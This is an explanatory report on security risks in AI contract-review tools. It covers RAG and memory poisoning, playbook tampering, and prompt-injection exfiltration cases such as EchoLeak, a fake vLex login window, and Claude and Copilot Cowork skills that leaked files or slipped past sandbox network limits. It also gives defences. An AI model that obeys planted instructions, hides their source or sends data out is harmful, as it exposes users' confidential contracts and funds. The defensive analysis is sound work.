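### Checking amounts, dates, parties and bank details

A few contract terms are worth checking separately because a small change to them can cost a lot of money. Software can list every amount, percentage, date, party name and account number in a draft. A person or another program then compares each one with a record that the assistant did not write, such as the approved budget or the signed summary of the deal.

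In the example agreement, the list would include the $1.2 million fee, the 99.9% uptime commitment, the twelve-month cap and the supplier's bank account. The software has to recognise numbers written as words, since a search for digits would miss the change from "twelve" to "two".

This check is most valuable for a first draft, which has no earlier version to compare with. Matching the halved figures in Måløy's report to the company's accounts would have exposed the error. A redline could not have, because Copilot had put those figures in the first draft.

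The customer should confirm bank details through a source outside the negotiation, because an attacker who altered the account number in the draft may also have sent the email that appears to confirm it. An employee should call the supplier on a telephone number from earlier dealings, not one from the draft, and read the account number aloud. The call takes a few minutes and protects payments of $1.2 million a year.

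Checking a list of figures does not catch changes to ordinary words. If "shall" becomes "may" in "the supplier shall restore the service within four hours", every number is still correct, but the supplier is no longer obliged to restore the service. The redline would show the changed word, which is why a customer needs both checks.

### When the comparison starts from the wrong version

A redline shows only what has changed since the baseline, the version the lawyer chose for comparison. Suppose nobody compares version 5 with version 4, and the lawyer saves version 5 as the agreed draft. The next day the AI assistant corrects the customer's address and produces version 6. A redline of version 6 against version 5 will show the new address but not any terms altered between versions 4 and 5.

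| Comparison | Differences found | Liability cap in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 6 with version 5 | The address | Two months' fees, not marked as a change |
| Version 6 with version 4 | The address, the payment deadline, the cap and the hidden paragraph | Two months' fees, marked as a change |

The first comparison is accurate, but it gives the lawyer false confidence. Comparing each version only with the one before it creates the same problem throughout a negotiation, because a missed change becomes part of every later baseline. Before signing, the lawyer should compare the final text directly with the last version that a person read and approved.

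The customer should keep that approved version where the assistant cannot edit it. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can confirm that nobody has replaced it since. But if the approved version came from an altered template, the wrong term was there before the negotiation began, and comparing drafts will not reveal it.

Once the lawyer finds the altered cap, the company also has to find out which other documents the assistant produced from the same source. According to TechRadar, Måløy suggests that every AI-generated document carry a record of its source material and the model's edits. Such a record would let the company trace the cap to the supplier's service description and search for other drafts based on that description, though it would not stop an attack.

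### When a changed definition alters an untouched clause

A redline marks changed words, but those words may also change the effect of a clause that has no marks. Suppose clause 9 caps the supplier's liability at "the Annual Fees", which clause 1 defines as everything the customer pays in a year. That amount is $1.2 million, which the payment clause states separately. If the assistant changes the definition to "the annual fees for support services", which come to $150,000, the cap falls to $150,000 with no change marked in clause 9.

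The customer still pays $1.2 million, but the cap has fallen to $150,000. The comparison software marks a few words in clause 1 and nothing in clause 9. A lawyer who looks only at the liability clause sees the agreed wording. The check of amounts may also find nothing wrong, because no figure in the contract has changed.

An AI reviewer may help here, but the available test results are discouraging. Roy Choudhury and colleagues planted several kinds of flaws in contracts, including misused defined terms, and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the contracts with misused terms no better than chance. A current model would probably do better if the lawyer gave it both versions of the definition and asked how the change affects each clause that uses the term.

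When a redline shows a changed definition, ordinary software can at least search for the defined term and add every clause that contains it to the lawyer's list. The lawyer then recalculates each affected amount under the new definition. In the example, the search for "Annual Fees" leads to clause 9, where the recalculated amount is $150,000 instead of $1.2 million.

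## Tampering with the templates, playbooks and memory the AI relies on

A redline cannot reveal a wrong term that was already in the template when drafting began. Contract tools use templates and several other kinds of material besides the contract itself, and anyone who changes that material can influence future contracts.

| Material | What the tool uses it for | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
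| Templates and clause libraries | Starting text for new drafts | Lawyers and contract managers |
| Playbook | Deciding which terms to accept, reject or renegotiate | Lawyers and contract managers |
| Past contracts and drafts | Examples and earlier terms, found by searching | Anyone whose documents the company stores, including counterparties |
| Developer's instructions | How the tool behaves in every conversation | The vendor or the company's own developers |
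| Saved memory | Facts and preferences carried over from earlier conversations | The user, and often the AI itself |

### One changed playbook entry

The supplier in the example agreement also has a playbook, under which its AI accepts a liability cap of up to twelve months' fees and sends anything higher to a lawyer. An employee with editing rights, or an outsider with a stolen account, could change "twelve" to "thirty-six". On a contract worth $1.2 million a year, the AI would then accept a cap of $3.6 million without involving a lawyer. If ten customers with contracts of that size asked for the higher cap, the supplier's maximum liability would rise by $24 million in total.

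None of the ten contracts contains planted text, so guards and OCR comparisons find nothing. A redline shows the higher cap, but the AI reports that the cap complies with the playbook, so a busy lawyer has little reason to question it. An attacker could harm a customer the same way by lowering the minimum cap in the customer's playbook.

AI systems do not always act on tampered guidance. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested the project guidance files that coding agents load at the start of every session. The researchers wrote malicious versions that either presented removing security checks as good practice or demanded it. They then ran two agents, one of them with two different models, on 36 programming tasks with and without these files. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. However, a model's training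 can enable it to recognise insecure code, but not to identify which cap the supplier's management approved. Changing a number in a playbook is therefore probably a more effective attack than inserting bad programming advice.

Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer, while OpenCode mentioned it almost exclusively in its reasoning. A contract tool should quote the playbook rule it applied, because a lawyer who sees "up to thirty-six months' fees" may remember that the limit used to be twelve.

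### How a planted passage reaches an answer

A playbook may be short enough to give to the model whole, but an archive of old contracts is too long. Tools therefore search the archive and give the model only the most relevant passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The tool first splits the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a lawyer asks a question, the tool converts it into an embedding too and scores each passage by how similar its embedding is to the question's. One common score multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The model then receives the few passages with the highest scores.

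Commercial systems often add steps. The consulting firm McKinsey told The Stack in 2025 that its internal assistant, Lilli, also searched by keyword, re-ranked and filtered the results, and cited the source documents in its answers.

A planted passage works only if the tool retrieves it and the model treats it as true. Suppose the customer stores every draft it receives, and one of the supplier's drafts states that the customer normally accepts caps of two months' fees. A year later, a lawyer asks the tool what cap the customer normally accepts. The tool is likely to retrieve the passage because it resembles the question, and the model may treat it as true because it reads like company policy.

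*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works on general-knowledge questions. The researchers took 100 questions for each of three databases and chose a wrong answer to each question. They had GPT-4 write passages supporting the wrong answers, with a target length of 30 words. Because the search system fetches text that closely resembles the question, they put the question itself at the start of each passage. This required no access to the search system or the model that answered.

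They planted five texts per question in each database, and the tool fetched five passages per question. In a database of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. In the other two databases, which were larger, it did so 99% and 91% of the time. The researchers also tried simpler planted texts, with these results in the Wikipedia database of 2.7 million passages:

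| Planted text | Share of fetched passages that were planted | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the wrong answer to the question | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The full attack put the question in front of a false passage. Without the question, the tool fetched the passage much less often, although the passage was persuasive. The tool always fetched the question alone, but it contained no false information to mislead the model. The full attack also worked better than an instruction, so a filter that looks only for instructions would miss the more effective text.

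The 97% success rate is probably too high for a contract archive. The attacker planted five texts and the tool fetched five passages, so nearly everything the model read came from the attacker. The rate fell when the tool fetched more than five passages, because the extra ones were genuine. It also fell to between 52% and 72% when an agent could run several searches before answering. The models tested were PaLM 2, GPT-4 and others of that period, and current models may be better at noticing when sources conflict.

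The size of the archive may matter too. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on searching building rules with AI, cites a reproduction of the attack in which success fell as the database grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. Zou and colleagues succeeded in databases of millions, so size alone cannot explain the drop. The number of genuine passages on the same subject may matter more. An encyclopedia has few passages that answer any one question, but a contract archive can contain thousands of liability clauses similar enough to compete with the planted one. Most of those clauses would no longer compete if the question named the supplier.

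Later attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and reported better results than earlier attacks. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses the same limit. This limit would hardly restrict a supplier, because the tool splits a 60-page contract into many passages, all of which the supplier can write.

### Why filtering the archive is difficult

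Zou and colleagues tried several defences. Rewording the lawyer's question before the search should make it match the planted text less closely, but the attack still succeeded 79–93% of the time. Removing duplicate passages changed nothing, because GPT-4 had written each planted passage separately. They also tried filtering out text to which a language model assigns a low probability, a sign of garbled writing. The planted passages were fluent, so a filter strict enough to catch most of them also flagged many genuine ones.

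*RAGSentinel* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures. A defence that examines only the wording of a planted passage relies on evidence the attacker controls, because the attacker writes the passage and can make it relevant, fluent and plausible.

Fact-checking doesn't solve the problem either, because planted text can be true but one-sided. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) studies such passages and points out that fact-checking defences rely on the planted text containing errors that someone can verify. In a contract archive, a supplier could submit three genuine agreements in which other customers accepted two-month caps and leave out the thirty in which they didn't. Each agreement would pass a fact check, but the AI might still report two months as the market norm.

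### Memories planted by companies

Assistants with a memory feature save facts and preferences from one conversation and use them in later ones. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to exploit this to promote themselves. Over 60 days, its researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that appeared in email traffic. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including legal services, and one sold security products.

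The links were typically behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as, for example, "a trusted source for citations". Website owners can easily add such a button with free software.

Microsoft counted attempts to add memories, not how many the assistants saved. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks on its own Copilot no longer worked. But every case involved a real business rather than a criminal gang, which makes it more plausible that a supplier would do the same. If a lawyer clicked such a button on a supplier's website, the assistant might treat the supplier's claims about its contract more favourably months later. Nobody appears to have tested this effect on contract review.

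Attackers can also plant memories through documents and web pages. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how security researcher Johann Rehberger uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein that contained planted instructions. Copilot summarised it normally and asked whether the summary had been helpful. When the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved the attacker's text as a memory, which then affected new conversations. Microsoft reported this fixed in December 2025.

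According to iTnews, Måløy, who also found the self-copying prompt in Word, disclosed in June 2026 that a malicious web page could make Copilot's summary feature save an unwanted memory. The memory then followed the user between web and work sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft has since fixed this flaw for all its customers, but researchers kept finding others. In August it patched one, found by the security company Varonis, that also allowed memory poisoning, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

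Experiments on other agents have had mixed results on how easy it is to plant a memory. Gadgil and Sunku (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with four models and found it difficult to use outside content to make them overwrite their memory files. Once planted text was in those files, however, it could affect both the current session and later ones. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a successful attack on OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4. The attacker disguised an email as a note the user had sent to himself. The agent saved the email's contents to the user's profile and left the email out of its summary of new messages, so the user saw no sign of the change. One successful run shows only that the attack is possible. The disguise may have helped, because an agent would reasonably save a note from its own user.

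A company may struggle to investigate a planted memory. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's memory is on by default, changes to it leave no entries in the audit log, and administrators can search and delete saved memories but cannot restrict what it saves. Microsoft's *RM569612* (2026), a roadmap entry published in August, describes a feature due in September that would keep old versions of memories for investigations.

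### Write access to McKinsey's assistant

An attacker who can rewrite the developer's instructions doesn't need to plant anything in a document. The best-documented case of outsiders gaining this kind of access involves Lilli, the AI platform that serves McKinsey's 43,000 employees. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security startup CodeWall, reports that the startup's autonomous AI agent broke into Lilli's database on 28 February 2026.

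The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of the addresses through which software connects to Lilli. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those was open to SQL injection because it copied field names from incoming requests straight into a database command. Within two hours, the agent could read and change everything in the production database. CodeWall says this database held the system prompts that controlled how Lilli answered, which sources it cited and what it refused. An attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. CodeWall does not say that it changed any.

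McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that a vulnerability existed and that the company fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not mention system prompts or write access.

The claim that outsiders could have rewritten Lilli's instructions therefore rests on CodeWall's account. CodeWall sells this kind of testing and, as the AI-testing company Promptfoo notes, did not publish the exact inputs it used. But CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication, which makes a serious error less likely.

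In a contract tool, the same access would let an attacker add an instruction to report every liability cap as compliant. The playbook would still contain the correct limit, so a lawyer who checked it would find nothing wrong. CodeWall says a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, but a company can configure a database to record every change.

### Controlling changes

A company's templates, playbook and system prompts each need a named owner, and a second person should compare the old and new wording before approving any change. The software has to enforce this for AI agents as well as employees, so that no employee could raise the supplier's limit to thirty-six months alone. CodeWall observes that system prompts rarely have access controls or a version history, so a buyer should ask the vendor about both.

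An attacker with direct access to the database can change its contents without going through the approval screen. To catch such changes, the company can keep the approved versions in a separate system and have ordinary software compare them with the live versions every day.

The company should also record who added each entry, when, and on the basis of which document or decision. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists such controls alongside filters and access rights. They suit contracts because the attacker can control the wording but not the company's own records. The tool should log which version of the playbook it used for each review. If the supplier discovers in May that someone altered the liability limit in March, it can use the log to find the contracts it has to check again.

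The company should keep documents it receives separate from precedents its lawyers have approved. When a lawyer asks what cap the company normally accepts, the tool should search only the approved precedents, so a claim in the supplier's old draft cannot reach the model. Signed contracts should not become precedents automatically, because the company may have accepted a low cap once for a special reason. This separation does not help if a lawyer approves a precedent without noticing the planted sentence, and it leaves the tool with fewer examples.

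Rehberger recommends that an assistant suggest each new memory and wait for approval unless the user clearly asked it to save something. A legal department can also turn memory off for contract work. In Copilot, this stops the assistant from using saved memories but does not delete them, so they could take effect again if someone turns memory back on.

### Tests with known answers

A company can also test the whole tool with contracts for which its lawyers have already worked out the correct result. It should run these tests after every change and at regular intervals, since an attacker will not announce a change. The choice of test contracts matters, as the supplier's altered liability limit shows:

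| Cap in the test contract | Correct result (limit of 12 months) | Result after tampering (limit of 36 months) | Does the test reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months' fees | Accept | Accept | No |
| 13 months' fees | Send to a lawyer | Accept | Yes |
| 60 months' fees | Send to a lawyer | Send to a lawyer | No |

Each important limit needs one test contract just inside it and one just outside, because a test set of only obviously good and obviously bad contracts would miss the change.

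Each test needs several runs because models' answers vary. If planted text changes the answer 30% of the time and the runs are independent, five runs will all come back correct about 17% of the time, and ten runs about 3%. The company should also store the expected answers where people who edit the playbook cannot change them.

These tests reveal only changes that affect the AI's answers to the test questions. A planted passage about one supplier may have no effect on a test contract with another, just as each text in *PoisonedRAG* targeted a single question. Saved memories usually belong to one user, so a test from a clean account will not reveal a memory planted in a lawyer's account. The company should run some tests from its lawyers' accounts.

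## How attackers reach stored contracts through AI tools and stolen accounts

An attacker needs access to a playbook, template or stored contract to change it. An outsider might get that access by stealing an employee's login. A supplier can instead send a document with planted text that exploits the access the customer's AI tool already has.

### How one document can expose the others

A tool can leak private files if it has access to them, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* that he has seen such attacks on a dozen products. Most contract tools meet the first two conditions, because they search the customer's contracts and read the other side's drafts.

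Attackers often extract contract data through the chat window. When an AI's answer includes a picture, the browser fetches it from a web address given in the answer. An attacker can plant text that instructs the model to find a number in another contract and put it in that address. The browser then sends the number to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. The supplier in the example agreement could use this to learn what a competitor charges the customer, or how low a liability cap the customer has accepted before.

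Johann Rehberger argues in Embrace The Red that a vendor can realistically enforce limits only on what leaves the AI system, because prompt injection has no guaranteed fix.

### EchoLeak and a shared Word file

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. The employee did not have to open the attacker's email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the attacker's instructions and put sensitive information into the address of a picture.

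Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past Microsoft's safeguards.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection | The email was worded as a request to its human recipient |
| Copilot removed outside links and pictures from its answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing them |
| The browser loaded pictures only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from any address |

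The researchers also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. According to Willison, they filled it with passages that resembled answers to common workplace questions, such as how to manage leave. The method is similar to *PoisonedRAG*, where planted passages began with the question the attacker expected. The researchers also wrote in the email that its recipient should never refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not reveal the source of the instructions.

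Aim told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Microsoft then changed its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Rehberger later showed a similar attack that started with a shared Word document, which is closer to contract work. The user opened Copilot in the document and typed only "hi there". Text in the document made Copilot search the user's mailbox for a particular email and leak its contents by loading a font from Rehberger's server. Microsoft had restricted fonts less tightly than pictures. A supplier's draft could carry the same kind of text, and the customer's lawyer would have an ordinary reason to open Copilot in it.

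### The false login window in Vincent AI

In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document uploaded to Vincent AI, a legal research assistant made by vLex, could produce a fake login window. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes a document with an extra witness quotation, in white text, that contained code for a web page. When the user asked for all the direct quotations, Vincent repeated the code and the browser ran it. A copy of the vLex login screen then covered the chat, and anything the user typed into it went to the attacker.

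Vincent had answered the question correctly, since the code was in one of the quotations. The fault was in the web page, which treated the answer as code, so a model better at resisting instructions might have produced the same window. The window also appeared inside the genuine vLex page, so a user who checked the address bar would have seen the right address.

PromptArmor found that Vincent's answers could also run scripts. A malicious script could have stolen the user's session token, which the browser keeps after login so that the user doesn't have to enter the password again, and a thief with that token can act as the user. Vincent saved the chats, so the script could run again each time someone reopened the chat containing it.

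PromptArmor sells risk assessments of AI products and lists large American law firms among its clients, so it benefits when buyers worry about such flaws. Its first account, *CaseBreak*, said the flaws exposed users to "remote code execution", which many readers would take to mean control of vLex's servers. The current version says PromptArmor found no such control and no way to take one customer's data from another's account. vLex fixed the flaws before PromptArmor published them, which supports the main finding.

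In *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, the lawyers Lee and Wood (2026) advise firms to rank AI tools by what they can execute rather than what they can read. By that measure, a tool that displays answers as plain text is safer than one that displays them as web pages, even if both read the same contracts.

### Agents that sent files out

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of its office agent Claude Cowork, PromptArmor made it leak a confidential file. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who gives the agent a folder of real estate documents and uploads a Word file found online. The Word file is disguised as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for an agent, and contains hidden text. Claude follows the hidden text and uploads a loan estimate, which includes partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account.

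Claude ran its code in a virtual machine that blocked nearly all outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's own. The machine did not check whose account received the file. PromptArmor tested its attack on Claude Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack also made the more resistant Opus 4.5 leak customer records.

Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw in another Claude product in October 2025. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake (Embrace The Red, *Claude Pirate*). When Anthropic released Cowork, it told users to watch for suspicious actions, which is little help to a lawyer who cannot see the hidden text. After PromptArmor's demonstration, Anthropic said it would update the virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*).

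Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a separate cloud product that largely uses Claude models. It normally asks the user before sending a message, unless the message is to that user. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack that used this exception. A skill with five malicious lines out of 81 made the agent collect download links for the user's recent files and put them in a Teams message to the user. Anyone with these links could download the files without logging in. When the user opened the message, it loaded images from the attacker's server, which leaked the links.

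The attack worked in all five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 55%, but even that would be enough for an attacker. The stronger Opus 4.7 model leaked more files because it searched more thoroughly.

PromptArmor treated this as a risk in the product's design and reported no fix. Administrators can block downloads from chosen sites, but employees can then view the files only in a browser, not in Word. That would be impractical for drafts under negotiation, but a company could accept it for signed contracts.

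PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* demonstrates a second Copilot Cowork flaw on a contract task. The user asked the agent to check a contract against a proposal, using a skill found online that included a malicious program. The program produced the requested report, but it also got around the agent's network restrictions and took commands from the researchers' server. The researchers could list the user's emails and read a thread about a deal, even after the user pressed stop. The attack needed no planted text in the contract, so checking the contract would not have revealed it.

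### How long the flaws lasted

Researchers staged all these attacks and identified no real victims in their reports. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers. But such a theft could be hard to notice because the victim might see only a broken image.

Customers were exposed for weeks or months while the vendors worked on fixes:

| Flaw | Researcher told the vendor | Fix | Time open after the report |
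|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |
| Copilot in Word | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 days |
| Claude file uploads | 25 October 2025 | Still open in mid-January 2026 | More than 11 weeks |
| Copilot Cowork network restrictions | 24 June 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 56 days |

Customers usually don't learn of such a flaw until the vendor or a researcher announces it, so they need controls that work even when the tool is flawed.

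### Breaches with real victims

Intruders have also broken into document services by more conventional means. On 24 April 2024, Dropbox learned that someone had entered the systems of Dropbox Sign, its electronic signing service. The intruder got in through an internal configuration tool, according to *Ciberattack aganist Dropbox Sign* by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

The intruder could read the names, email addresses and account settings of all users. For some users, the breach also exposed phone numbers, hashed passwords, and the keys and tokens that connect other programs to an account, according to The Record. It also exposed the names and email addresses of people who had signed a document without creating an account, according to a report carried by Vulners. A company without an account could therefore be affected because a supplier used the service.

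Dropbox said it had no evidence that the intruder opened any agreements or templates. It closed all sessions, reset passwords and restricted what the keys could do. Without those steps, a stolen key might have let the intruder send documents through a customer's account, depending on the key's permissions. Even the list of names was useful to a fraudster, because it identified people used to receiving signature requests.

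In September 2026, Thomson Reuters disclosed that an unauthorised party had copied files from C-Track, its court software. The Hacker News' *Thomson Reuters Court Software Breach May Have Exposed SSNs and Sealed Data* (2026) reports that the files may contain personal and sealed information. Both breaches show that intruders can reach services that hold legal documents, but neither shows that they are changing stored contracts.

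### How stolen access becomes a changed contract

What an attacker can change depends on what they have stolen:

| What the attacker has | What they can read | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked copy of the agreement | Its fee, payment dates and signatories | Nothing in the store, but they can write a convincing false amendment |
| A lawyer's login with read-only access | Every contract the lawyer can open | Nothing in the store |
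| A lawyer's login with editing rights | The same contracts | Drafts, templates and recorded bank details |
| A login to a signing service | Agreements in that account | They can withdraw a document or send a new one for signature |

Suppose an attacker steals the login of the customer's lawyer shortly before the parties sign the example agreement. The attacker could replace the final draft with a copy that names a different bank account, and the parties might sign it. After the parties sign, the attacker could change the account number in the contract record. An employee who then asked the AI tool where to send the fee would get the wrong answer, even though the tool had read the record correctly.

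Stealing the supplier's login to a signing service could be more effective. The attacker could then send the customer a one-page amendment that changes only the bank account. The request would come from the supplier's real account, so an email filter that checks for forged senders would not block it.

A stolen login can also give an attacker lasting influence over an AI agent. Copilot Cowork loads skills from a folder in the user's online storage. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) warns that anyone who can write to that storage can plant a skill that the agent may use in later sessions. Changing the password would lock the attacker out but leave the skill in place, so the company should also check the folder after a login is stolen.

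Payment fraud is a much larger proven problem than attacks through AI. In business email compromise, a criminal breaks into or imitates a business email account and persuades someone to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of this crime in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. That average is slightly more than one month's fee under the example agreement. Most of the money moved by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

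These losses show that criminals already make large sums by redirecting business payments. However, they cover every kind of business payment, and the FBI does not say how many involved a contract or an AI tool. They also exclude losses that victims never reported.

### Limiting what an account or tool can reach

Contract tools should have read-only access by default. Planted text then cannot make the tool overwrite a stored contract, though it may still make the tool leak one. When a lawyer needs an edit, the tool can save it as a new draft and leave the original unchanged.

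Approval screens are useful only if the software waits for the user's answer before acting. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an assistant that saved its changes to a document before the user approved them, which was enough to leak data. Notion has since fixed this. For Copilot Cowork, PromptArmor advises companies to forbid the "Don't ask again" option, so that the agent needs approval each time it sends an email or changes a file, though it can still message its own user without approval.

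Limiting the AI tool's permissions to one matter at a time reduces how much a single document can expose. If the customer stores 1,000 contracts and 12 of them belong to the negotiation with the supplier, the tool should have access to only those 12 while it reads the supplier's draft. Copilot Cowork instead starts with access to everything its user can open, including folders from old projects and sites shared with the whole company. A company should remove unneeded permissions before it turns on such an agent.

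Vincent lets users restrict a collection of documents to named people. PromptArmor recommends this for collections that may include untrusted files, because it keeps colleagues from using an infected document in their own chats.

Per-matter permissions conflict with a main use of contract tools, asking the same questions about every contract at once. The tool must then read text from hundreds of counterparties alongside the company's most sensitive terms. For this work, the company should rely more on blocking the routes by which data could leave the tool.

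### Blocking the ways out

A contract tool rarely needs to load anything from an outside website to answer a question about a contract. The safest setting is to display answers without outside pictures, fonts or clickable links, and to block the tool's other connections to the internet. This would have blocked the route used in EchoLeak, but it would not have protected Copilot Cowork's users, because the pictures loaded in Teams. The restriction therefore also has to cover any program that displays the agent's messages.

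An attacker can get around a list of approved addresses by sending data through a service on the list. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service, and Claude Cowork's files went out through Anthropic's approved address. A buyer should ask the vendor whether any approved service can forward data elsewhere or accept uploads to someone else's account. After finding the Claude flaw, Embrace The Red suggested letting the virtual machine communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

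Google and OpenAI use another partial defence, according to Embrace The Red. Their assistants automatically open only web addresses already in a public search index. An address made up to carry a stolen liability cap would not be in the index. Rehberger says attackers can still leak small amounts of data, which may be enough to reveal a contract's price or cap, since each is only a few digits.

### Protecting logins and keeping old versions

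A password typed into the false Vincent window would have gone to the attacker. A one-time code from a phone might not have protected the account, because an attacker can enter it on the real site before it expires. Passkeys and hardware security keys resist this kind of phishing because each works only with the website where the user registered it. The false window came from a different site, so it could not have used a key registered with vLex.

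These keys do not protect a session that is already open, because a thief with the session token doesn't need to log in. The contract store should therefore end sessions after a short time and require a new login before anyone changes bank details or downloads many files. Accounts that connect one program to another need similar protection, because no person is there to notice a strange request. Each should have its own access key with few permissions, which the company can cancel quickly.

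Version history lets the company find and reverse a change. The store should keep every version of a contract, with the same kind of change records as the playbook, and note whether a person or an AI tool made each change. Neither ordinary users nor the AI tool should be able to delete this history. An administrator's account can be stolen too, so the company needs a copy outside that account's control. The FBI recommends backups that nobody can alter or delete as protection against ransomware. Such backups would also preserve a contract's original terms.

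A change history helps little if nobody checks it before the next payment. The store should alert the contract's owner whenever a bank account, liability cap or signed file changes, through a channel that the person making the change does not control. An intruder who has taken over the lawyer's mailbox can delete an alert sent only there.

### Confirming bank details

If the supplier's bank account changes after signing, the customer should phone the supplier to check, as it does before signing, even if the change arrives as a signed amendment. The phone number should come from a supplier record that users of the contract store cannot edit, because an intruder who can change the account number in the store may be able to change the phone number too. A second employee should then approve the new account before the first payment to it.

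If a request came through the signing service, confirming it there is no safer than confirming it by email. A phone call protects less if the attacker can imitate the supplier's voice, but the attacker would also have to intercept the customer's call to a known number.

If money has gone to the wrong account, the customer should contact its bank at once and report the fraud. The FBI has a team that tries to recover such payments, and it depends on victims reporting them quickly.

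## What hashes and digital signatures protect, and what they miss

Backups let a company restore a contract's original terms, but someone first has to notice that the file has changed. Hashes and digital signatures let software detect a change without anyone rereading the contract.

### How a hash reveals a change

A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash. The common SHA-256 function always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDFs with the same hash under SHA-1, an older and weaker function, so a contract store should not rely on SHA-1.

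Suppose the liability cap in clause 9 of the example agreement is written in figures, as "12 months' fees". After the parties sign, an intruder deletes the "1". Even a tiny edit changes half the bits of a hash on average, so about 60 of the 64 characters will differ. The hashes below are invented.

| | Signed file | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cap in clause 9 | 12 months' fees ($1.2 million) | 2 months' fees ($200,000) |
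| Start of the hash | 9f3c27a1 | 41d8e05b |

To check a stored contract, a company recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one it recorded at signing. A mismatch shows that the file changed, but the company has to compare the file with a backup to find the changed term. Harmless changes also alter the hash, as when saving a Word file again updates a date inside it. Hashes therefore work best for signed files, which should never change.

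The recorded hash needs protection too. If an intruder can replace both the file and the hash stored beside it, the two will match.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets the customer check a file without a trusted list of hashes. The signer has two related keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can have. If the supplier signs the agreement, the process has four steps:

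1. The supplier's software computes the hash of the final file.
2. It uses the hash and the private key to compute the signature, which it attaches to the file.
3. The customer's software computes the hash again from the file it received.
4. It uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash.

If the cap has changed to two months' fees, step 3 gives a different hash and the check in step 4 fails. The intruder cannot make a new signature in the supplier's name without the supplier's private key. The usual security standard for signatures requires that even an attacker who can get any number of chosen files signed cannot produce a valid signature for a different file.

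The customer also needs to know that the public key belongs to the supplier, because an intruder could sign the altered file with another key and produce a valid signature. A certificate, issued by an organisation that the customer's software trusts, connects the key to a name. The customer should check who signed as well as whether the signature is valid.

### Typed names and pictures of signatures

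Many people sign a contract by typing their name or pasting in a scan of their handwritten signature. *Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021) excludes these images from its study of PDF signatures because they do not protect a document's integrity. Anyone can change the contract's terms and leave the image in place. Software can look for traces of editing in an unsigned PDF, but *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) notes that common scanners return raw indicators without a verdict.

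An unsigned PDF can imitate what a PDF reader displays for a valid signature. SEC Consult's *Visual Signature Spoofing in PDFs* describes how Tobias Friese built unsigned files that drew a fake signature bar and details panel. The fake was convincing in Acrobat Reader DC, but he could not make it work in Foxit Reader or Okular. It relied on JavaScript and lagged when the user scrolled. Turning off JavaScript or opening the file in another program exposes it.

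### Timestamps and audit records

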